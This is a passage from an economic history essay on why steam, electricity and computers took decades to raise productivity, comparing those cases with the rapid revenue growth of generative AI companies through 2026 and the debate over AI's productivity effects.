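### Stationary steam engines

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and the first ones went to work in 1776. Crafts estimated what steam added to British labour productivity growth, in percentage points a year:

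| | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary engines | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Railways | – | – | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| All steam | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The usual estimate of steam's delay, about 80 years, runs from Watt's patent to 1850, when the period of steam's largest contribution to the economy began. Railways accounted for two-thirds of that contribution, and the first major line opened 61 years after the patent. Stationary engines made their largest contribution after 1870, more than a century after the patent.

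Nobody recorded the sales of engine makers, so the first table uses a rough estimate of what owners spent on steam power each year, including coal, wages and interest. In 1850 Britain had about 487,500 steam horsepower. Each horsepower cost £13.40 a year in a Manchester textile mill, which implies total spending of £6.5 million, or 1.2% of GDP. Engine makers earned much less. Even at £50 per horsepower, owners would have spent less than £1 million a year on the capacity they added between 1830 and 1850.

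### The productivity J-curve

David attributed the delays of electricity and computers to the time firms needed to reorganise. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, showed that reorganisation would also distort the productivity figures. Their argument has four steps:

1. A firm buys new equipment, which statisticians record as investment.
2. The firm also pays its staff to redesign processes, train colleagues and adapt software. This complementary investment creates lasting assets, but national accounts mostly treat it as a running cost. The firm seems to be producing less with the same staff, so its measured productivity is too low.
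3. The new processes start to pay off. Statisticians do not know that the firm owns these extra assets, so they attribute the additional output to greater efficiency, and measured productivity growth is too high.
4. Eventually the hidden investment and the stock of hidden assets grow at the same rate. The two errors then cancel out, and measured growth is correct again.

On a graph, the error first dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

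A firm might again move ten of its 100 workers to redesigning its warehouses, but this time the new warehouses are better than the old ones. If each worker produces $100,000 of output a year, measured output falls from $10 million to $9 million a year during the two-year project, although the firm is also creating $1 million a year of hidden assets. In the third year the ten workers return to their old jobs, and the $2 million of hidden assets earn a return of 15%, or $300,000, which brings measured output to $10.3 million. Official productivity has fallen by 10% and then risen by 14%, but the firm's true TFP never changed, because the extra $300,000 is an ordinary return on an investment.

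For the whole economy, the error in each year's growth is:

*Understatement of TFP growth = hidden investment per dollar of recorded investment × recorded investment as a share of output × (growth of that investment − growth of the capital stock)*

If businesses spend 2% of output on software, and each dollar of it comes with $9 of hidden investment, the hidden investment equals 18% of output. If software investment grows by 7% a year and the capital stock by 2%, official figures understate TFP growth by 18% of the 5-point difference, or 0.9 percentage points. If software investment then stops growing while the capital stock still grows by 2%, official figures overstate TFP growth by 18% of 2 points, or about 0.4 points.

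### Estimates for software and hardware

Hidden investment does not appear in company accounts, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred it from firms' market values. If a firm with an extra $1 of research assets is worth an extra $2, the second dollar may reflect assets that its accounts leave out. They found roughly this ratio for research and development. They had no similar data for computers, so they assumed that each dollar of software or hardware went with $10 of market value. An earlier study had estimated about $12, with a standard error of $4.

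The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimated that counting the hidden assets tied to computers and software would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above its official level at the end of 2017. A revised draft of the paper put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. Hardware accounted for only about three percentage points of the 2017 gap, and software for most of the rest. Research spending was large, but it had grown so steadily that the uncounted output from building hidden assets and the uncounted input from using them almost cancelled out.

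Hardware had entered the later part of the curve by 2017. Investment in it had slowed since the dot-com crash, so official figures were slightly overstating productivity growth. For software, official figures still understated productivity, and the gap was growing.

These corrections do not explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 version, which used somewhat larger corrections, they added 0.90 percentage points a year to TFP growth in 1995–2004 but only 0.45 points in 2005–17. They therefore increased the estimated slowdown from 1.23 points to 1.68.

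The size of the estimates depends on the assumption that the extra market value comes from useful hidden assets. Investors also pay for monopoly power, which can make a software company very valuable without making the economy more productive. They sometimes pay too much, as in 1845 and 2000.

*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. It found that hidden investment tied to software led official figures to understate American TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year. Adding research and organisational spending raised the understatement to 1.6 points in 2019. The effect of software was mostly below 0.4 points in Germany and Britain, and close to zero in France and Japan.

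They suggested that firms elsewhere relied on American software and were reluctant to spend heavily on reorganisation. If so, buying a new technology does not automatically start a J-curve. But the result would look much the same if investors were paying for the market power of large American technology companies. The study also had no data on individual firms' software and estimated it from industry averages.

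There is much less evidence for the payoff stage than for the initial dip. Neither study found that the payoff had begun for American software. Bounfour and colleagues noted that American productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, and attributed the faster growth to digitalisation in services. That may be the payoff, but the pandemic also changed how firms worked during those years.

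Studies that do not use share prices provide better evidence. Basu and Fernald's finding that technology investment paid off years later fits the J-curve. A 2003 study they wrote with two co-authors, which Crafts cited, also found the initial dip, with lower TFP growth in industries that were investing heavily in information technology at the time.

### How quickly technologies reach other countries

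*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after it was invented, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

Records often don't show when a technology arrived in a country, so researchers infer the date from how its use grew. Use tends to follow a similar curve in every country. If the technology arrives late, the curve starts later, and if people use it less, the whole curve is lower. Researchers can therefore separate how late a technology arrived (the adoption lag) from how much the country used it after that (the depth of use).

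Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies in up to 139 countries. Their results include:

| | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average depth of use (advanced economies = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
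| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

Across all 31 technologies, one invented a century after another had an adoption lag about two-thirds shorter.

Some of this improvement comes from the method. The data for 4G end in 2023, 14 years after its launch, so a country that takes 30 years to adopt it cannot yet appear in the average. Invention dates are also debatable. The study dates electric cars to a General Motors prototype of 1973, although American power stations were charging electric cars in 1902. Still, the difference between 75 years for rail freight and 14 for personal computers is too large for these problems to explain.

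*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries had become more alike over two centuries, while the gap in how much they used each technology had widened. Fink and colleagues confirmed this for technologies invented before 1990. They found that the gap was narrowing for later technologies, but the only ones they covered were three generations of mobile network, and the data measure how many people live within range of a signal, not how many use it.

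These lags measure the time until a technology arrives, not until it raises productivity. Personal computers reached other countries about five times as fast as railways had, but information technology took longer to reach its peak contribution in the United States than railways did in Britain. If shallow use holds back the gains, faster arrival will not shorten the delay much.

### High costs and old equipment

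Reorganisation does not explain every delay. Crafts thought the main obstacle for steam was its cost. One steam horsepower cost a textile mill £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. As the cost fell to £13.40 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910, steam's contribution to growth rose.

Watt's engines used steam at low pressure and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. The high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed about five. Arthur Woolf had pioneered high-pressure engines in Cornwall decades earlier because coal was very expensive there, but they were not profitable in textile mills until a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s.

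The American record also supports this explanation. Steam became cheaper than water power in most places only in the 1850s, and it supplied more horsepower than water by the 1860s. Manufacturers seem to have switched within about a decade of steam becoming cheaper, which leaves little delay for reorganisation to explain.

High cost explains the delay less well for electricity than for computers, because fuel for power was at most about 3% of a factory's costs. Computers' high early prices limited them to the most valuable tasks, and their contribution to the economy peaked when chip prices were falling fastest.

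Firms may also wait for old equipment to wear out before replacing it. Suppose an old power system costs $60 a year to run, while a new one costs $50 to run and $30 a year to finance. A firm that has already paid for the old system would raise its annual costs from $60 to $80 by switching. A new firm would have to finance either system. If the old type also cost $30 a year to finance, the new firm would choose the new type, at $80 a year instead of $90. The better technology would then spread only as new firms opened and old equipment failed.

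Factory owners were slow to electrify because they would not abandon multi-storey factories that still worked. Reluctance to replace working equipment does not explain the delays for steam or computers. British water power grew from 160,000 horsepower in 1830 to 230,000 in 1870, so firms were still adding water power a century after Watt's patent. Firms adopting computers scrapped their mechanical calculators quickly.

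Every technology also started out too small to affect growth much. In 1830, steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. But starting small doesn't explain why some technologies stayed small for so long.

### When fast sales should mean a short delay

If small size is the main obstacle, faster revenue growth should shorten the delay. An industry that starts at 0.01% of GDP and outgrows the economy by 15% a year takes 33 years to reach 1%. If it outgrows the economy by 50% a year, it takes 11 years.

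If high cost is the obstacle, fast sales are a good sign only when they come from many industries. Sales to a few industries show that the technology is worth its price to current buyers, but not that it is cheap enough for anyone else. Early steam engines pumped water out of mines profitably while many mills still did better with water wheels. Falling prices can also hold revenue down while more users become able to afford the technology.

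Where old equipment is the obstacle, the delay depends mainly on how long that equipment lasts. Sales to new firms can grow very fast without indicating when established firms will switch. Sales that replace working equipment are a better guide to that, because those buyers have decided not to wait for their old equipment to wear out.

Of the explanations for the delay, the J-curve gives the least reason to expect a short one. Firms can buy a technology much faster than they can reorganise around it, and when they buy it quickly, measured productivity looks worse at first. In the software example, if investment grew by 17% a year instead of 7%, TFP growth would be understated by 2.7 percentage points instead of 0.9.

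## Generative AI's revenue set beside the earlier cases

OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020. It earned only about $28 million in 2022, the year it released ChatGPT, but sales then grew very quickly. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, added together the annualized run rates of OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic. The last row of this table brings their series up to date:

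| | Combined run rate ($ billion) | Growth since previous row, as a yearly rate | As a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | – | 0.007% |
| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 3.1-fold | 0.02% |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | 4.7-fold | 0.1% |
| August 2026 | 105 | 7.5-fold | 0.3% |
| October–November 2026 | 131 | just over 2-fold | 0.4% |

Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on 31 October, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. It had risen by about 14% in a month, but the company warned investors that growth would slow, possibly sharply. OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported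 that its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's own expectations.

A run rate is higher than recent revenue when sales are growing. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Its revenue under standard accounting rules was $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

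The two companies also record sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full $100 and treats the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its sales through cloud providers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's reported revenue by 6% to 10%.

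The difference matters more for OpenAI. Press reports in September put its run rate at $70 billion, and AI shares fell in October on news that it was much lower (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). The $70 billion had counted partners' sales in full. Counting partners' sales this way, the two companies' combined run rate is about $150 billion, compared with about $125 billion on OpenAI's usual basis. The larger figure better measures what customers spend on the models.

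### The whole industry without double counting

Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI from all suppliers in the year to June 2026. It put June's spending at an annual rate of $175 billion. The newsletter's founder, Azeem Azhar, described these estimates in an interview published as excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*.

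Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* explains how the estimate avoids double counting. Suppose a programmer pays $100 for Cursor, a coding tool. Cursor might pay $60 of that to use models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which might pay $30 to a cloud provider. The three companies' revenue totals $190, but Exponential View counts only the programmer's $100, crediting $40 to Cursor, $30 to the model maker and $30 to the cloud provider.

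The researchers examined about a thousand companies and built financial models of the largest. Many inputs are press reports or estimates, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon do not publish their AI revenue consistently. The researchers checked the total against chip purchases and data centre capacity. Their September 2025 forecast had been too low.

But the $110 billion total also includes what AI companies spend renting computers to train new models. They pay for some of this with investors' money, so the total overstates what users of AI paid. That may help explain why, according to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, data centre operators kept about three-quarters of the $30 billion spent in the first quarter of 2026.

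The $110 billion is easier to compare with older technologies, because their revenue shares are also based on a full year's sales. It equals about 0.35% of US GDP, or 0.09% of world GDP. The $175 billion rate equals about 0.55% of US GDP, or 0.15% of world GDP.

| | First sale | Years to 0.1% of GDP | Years to 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, Britain | 1830 | about 3 | about 14 |
| Electricity, US | 1882 | about 8 | about 39 |
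| Computers, US | 1951 | about 9 | about 30 |
| Online advertising, US | 1994 | 12 | not after 31 |
| Cloud computing, world | 2006 | about 13 | not after 20 |
| Generative AI, against US GDP | 2020 | about 5 | not after 6 |
| Generative AI, against world GDP | 2020 | about 6 | not after 6 |

Generative AI has therefore grown faster relative to the economy than any of these technologies except railways. The two companies' run rate of $131 billion is still small, and would have to grow about 2.4-fold to reach 1% of US GDP. That would take under ten months if the run rate tripled every year, 15 months if it doubled, and about two years if it grew by 50%.

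### Is AI growing three times faster than earlier waves?

Azhar said that AI revenue was growing about three times faster than the internet, mobile and cloud computing had. One way to test this is to measure how long each took to rise from 0.02% to 0.1% of US GDP:

| | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Online advertising | 1998–2006 | 8 |
| Amazon Web Services | 2013–18 | about 5 |
| Mobile advertising | 2012–15 | 3 |
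| OpenAI and Anthropic | start of 2025 to start of 2026 | 1 |

By this measure, three times is a conservative claim, although a stock market crash interrupted online advertising's growth. The gap in growth rates is smaller. The two AI companies' combined run rate grew by about 280% a year in 2024 and 2025, while online advertising grew by 135% a year from 1996 to 2000.

Generative AI revenue took about as long as iPhone revenue to reach 0.2% of US GDP. The iPhone's worldwide revenue reached that level a little over three years after it went on sale. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached it in about April 2026, almost three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. AI revenue grew faster than iPhone revenue once it was large.

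The claim is therefore roughly right for the internet and the cloud, though not for every product. It also compares AI's growth during a spurt with other technologies' growth over longer periods that include slower years.

### Six years to the size of the world economy

If revenue triples every year, it grows ninefold in two years, which You and Bye rounded to tenfold. Three tenfold increases would turn $100 billion into $100 trillion, so they calculated that AI revenue would match the world economy in about six years. World GDP is now closer to $120 trillion, which adds a few months.

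You and Bye called this calculation very naive and did not present it as a forecast. They expected growth to slow as the companies used up the easiest technical improvements, their products matured and most potential customers signed up. The calculation is useful because it shows that either growth slows within about six years or AI will have reshaped the whole economy by then.

It does not show which will happen. If the two companies' revenue tripled in the first year, doubled in the second, grew by 50% in the third and by 25% a year after that, it would reach about $2.3 trillion after six years, or roughly 1.4% of world GDP by then. That would be a very large industry, but smaller relative to the economy than British railways were in 1850.

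You and Bye thought the outcome depended on whether revenue comes mainly from better models or from more people using existing ones. Growth from wider use fades after a few years, while each big improvement in the models might start a new round of growth. This had already happened once when they wrote. Epoch AI, the research group that employs them, found that OpenAI's revenue grew at a rate of 13.8-fold a year for most of 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and then at 3.2-fold a year until August 2025. A second spurt began around the end of 2025, when AI agents became good enough to write and test software with little help.

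OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months in the autumn of 2026, which may mean that the second spurt is ending too. But two months is a short time, and customers may have moved to Anthropic, whose revenue was still rising.

### Coding as the first big use

In 1902 American power stations earned 83% of their electric income from lighting, and AI companies may depend on programming in a similar way. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, called coding agents the first big general use of generative AI and attributed the year's surge in demand to them. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $30 billion before these agents worked well, so other uses already supported a sizeable business. The companies do not publish their revenue by use, as the electricity census did for power stations.

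Other evidence also suggests that heavy use is concentrated. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) examined data on millions of conversations with Claude. Occupations whose share of use exceeded their share of employment, such as programmers and scientists, made up only about an eighth of American jobs. According to Azhar, the median company using the payments firm Ramp spent $11 per employee per month on AI, even though Ramp's customers tend to be early adopters of technology.

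Some programming budgets may also shrink. Evans reported that Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget by about mid-year, and that its chief operating officer found it hard to link the spending to specific gains. Other companies were trying to limit use, though Salesforce increased its budget tenfold.

Growth in generative AI revenue from a second market would resemble the growth of income from electric motors after 1902. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, for example, plans to spend $500 million on its own AI tools. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, but many of them may be buying the same coding tools.

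Cheaper programming can help a firm build the software it needs to use AI elsewhere, whereas a lamp did not help a factory owner install motors. Coding revenue could therefore be a better sign of wider change than lighting revenue was, if firms use the new software to reorganise their work.

### Money moved from older products

Some AI revenue replaces other spending, as some cloud revenue replaced purchases of servers. OpenAI's advertising business competes for money that companies already spend on advertising elsewhere. Evans described how software companies' share prices fell steeply early in 2026 because investors expected AI to bring those companies more competitors.

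The same $30 of AI revenue can bring different gains to the economy, depending on what the AI replaces. If a firm pays $30 for an AI tool and cancels a $35 software subscription, it saves $5. If the tool instead does work that used to cost $100 in staff time, and the staff move to equally useful work, the gain is $70.

The social saving formula gives a rough estimate of how much generative AI saves. If AI does for $1 what used to cost $2, the saving equals AI's revenue, which was about 0.09% of world GDP in the year to June 2026. If the old method cost $10, the estimated saving is 0.8%, or about 0.2% after allowing for people buying less at the higher price, assuming a price elasticity of 1.

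These figures leave out the value of free use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that American consumer surplus from generative AI had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, about 0.55% of US GDP, up from $112 billion twelve months before.

### Construction ahead of revenue

AI companies and their suppliers are building far ahead of current sales. In the first quarter of 2026, customers spent $30 billion on generative AI, while Nvidia sold $81.6 billion of chips and other chip designers sold about $15 billion, by DeLong's account. Chip sales were more than three times the revenue from AI services. By comparison, British railway construction in 1847 cost more than four times the railways' receipts in 1848.

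Railway construction equalled 7.3% of British GDP in 1847, whereas AI chips were selling at a rate of about 0.3% of world GDP. The chip figure leaves out buildings and power supply, but it includes some chips used for other work.

Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion on computing, or about 11 years of revenue at its October run rate, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $71 billion is due within a year, and roughly half of the total is due by the end of 2030. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay even if it does not need the capacity.

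Evans rejected the comparison with the fibre boom because telecommunications companies built networks before customers needed them, whereas AI companies cannot get enough computers to meet demand. The two cases do differ in this respect. At most about 10% of American long-distance fibre was in use after the crash, while Azhar estimated that SpaceX would recover its $26 billion investment in AI computing in 21 months from a single contract with Anthropic.

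But full data centres do not prove that demand will last. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, own large stakes in Anthropic and also rent computers to it. Ehsan noted that it is hard to tell how much of this cloud demand would exist without their investment. Lucent's loans to its customers caused a similar problem in 2000. DeLong asked whether customers find AI useful now or are paying to be ready for better versions, and concluded that nobody knows.

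About three in four past booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust, by Warren and Gildea's count. If the AI boom does too, it may leave less useful infrastructure behind than earlier ones did. Railway track and fibre stayed useful for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years. The buildings and power connections would last longer.

### Why adoption could be faster this time

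A firm can start using AI without laying wires or replacing its building, because its staff already have computers and internet connections. Stanford HAI reported that generative AI reached about 53% of people within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than personal computers or the internet.

AI has spread quickly, but most people still use it lightly, and light use held back the gains from many earlier technologies. Baily and colleagues cited a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which half of American workers had used AI at work, but only 13% used it every day. In March 2026, about 17% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. A McKinsey survey found a much higher share, 88%, mainly because it covered many more large companies.

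Baily and colleagues asked what kind of invention generative AI is. In Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, they compared three possibilities:

- A light bulb raises productivity while people are adopting it. Once everyone has one, output per hour stays higher but stops growing faster than before. If such an invention raised output by 5% over ten years, it would add about half a percentage point a year and then nothing.
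- A dynamo, the machine that generates electric current, leads to further inventions, such as better factory layouts, and keeps improving. Each new use brings another temporary gain, so growth stays higher for longer.
- A microscope makes research itself more productive. New ideas arrive faster in many fields, which can raise growth for as long as researchers keep benefiting.

"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" concludes that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. The evidence that it resembles the dynamo is fairly good. Programmers have built agents, office assistants and robot controls on top of AI models, and the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months until 2024.

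The evidence that AI was acting like the microscope, as a tool for research, was weaker. American patents related to AI rose by about half after 2018, but most of that rise came before ChatGPT, and such patents mainly measure research on AI rather than research done with it. From 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research, which shows they were interested in it but not whether it produced results.

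Faster thinking may also leave researchers waiting for slower steps, such as testing. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. If finding ideas takes a fifth of a project's time and testing them takes the rest, finding ideas instantly would let a laboratory finish at most 25% more projects. A larger gain would require faster testing, or AI that picks better ideas to test.

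The same limit applies to redesigning work. AI can write new software and draft new procedures, but managers still have to agree on them and staff have to learn them. Baily and colleagues expected a noticeable rise in productivity but were very uncertain about its size and timing. They also pointed out that earlier digital technologies already contribute to current growth. If those contributions are fading, generative AI must replace them before it can raise the growth rate.

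### American productivity so far

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose by 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the latest quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Manufacturing productivity rose by only 0.3%. For nonfarm business as a whole, growth in the other three quarters must have averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%, so a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend.

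The 2.1% productivity growth is above the 1.5% a year of the business cycle before the pandemic, but no higher than the average since late 2019. Productivity is therefore not growing noticeably faster than it did before ChatGPT.

AI companies' own efficiency gains can have had only a small effect on this. Even if all $110 billion of sales had been American and the industry's TFP had grown by 10% a year, the direct contribution would have been about 0.04 percentage points. If TFP had grown by 46% a year, as in chipmaking in the late 1990s, the contribution would have been 0.16 points. Any larger effect has to come from investment in equipment or from AI's customers.

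In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the productivity J-curve, argued in the *Financial Times* that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. He reasoned that output had kept rising while employers added few jobs, and he took the faster growth as a sign that firms were starting to benefit from their earlier hidden investment in AI.

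The best reply to Brynjolfsson is that productivity growth sped up before firms had made much of that investment, and that the later figure of 2.1% is less impressive. Weak hiring can also raise output per hour for a while without any new technology. But early estimates are unreliable, as those for 1996 were, so revisions could still support him.

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects much smaller gains. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he preferred a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. It grew only 0.2% over the year to late 2025. TFP growth leaves out capital deepening, so one would expect it to be lower than growth in output per hour.

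Frey's main argument is about the need to check AI's output, which he calls the verification tax. A spreadsheet does arithmetic reliably, but an AI system can produce a convincing but wrong answer, so an expert has to check it. If a report takes an hour to write and 20 minutes to check, AI saves 40 minutes. If checking takes 70 minutes, using AI wastes ten minutes. In one study, AI raised productivity by 14% in customer support, where answers were easy to judge. In another, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI.

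That second result is the weakest part of Frey's case, because the programmers used tools from early 2025. Customers have since paid tens of billions of dollars for coding agents that can test their own work. Checking should take people less time wherever a computer can do it. His argument is stronger in law, medicine and management, where a person usually has to judge the result and take responsibility for it.

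*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI will take decades to change the economy, as electricity did, because people and institutions adapt slowly even when the technology improves fast. The paper notes that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate is now more than 30 times what it was in mid-2024, so those hours are a poor guide to present use. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start, just as new factories could use electric motors without rebuilding. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that most people work for established firms, and that buying AI is much quicker than reorganising around it.
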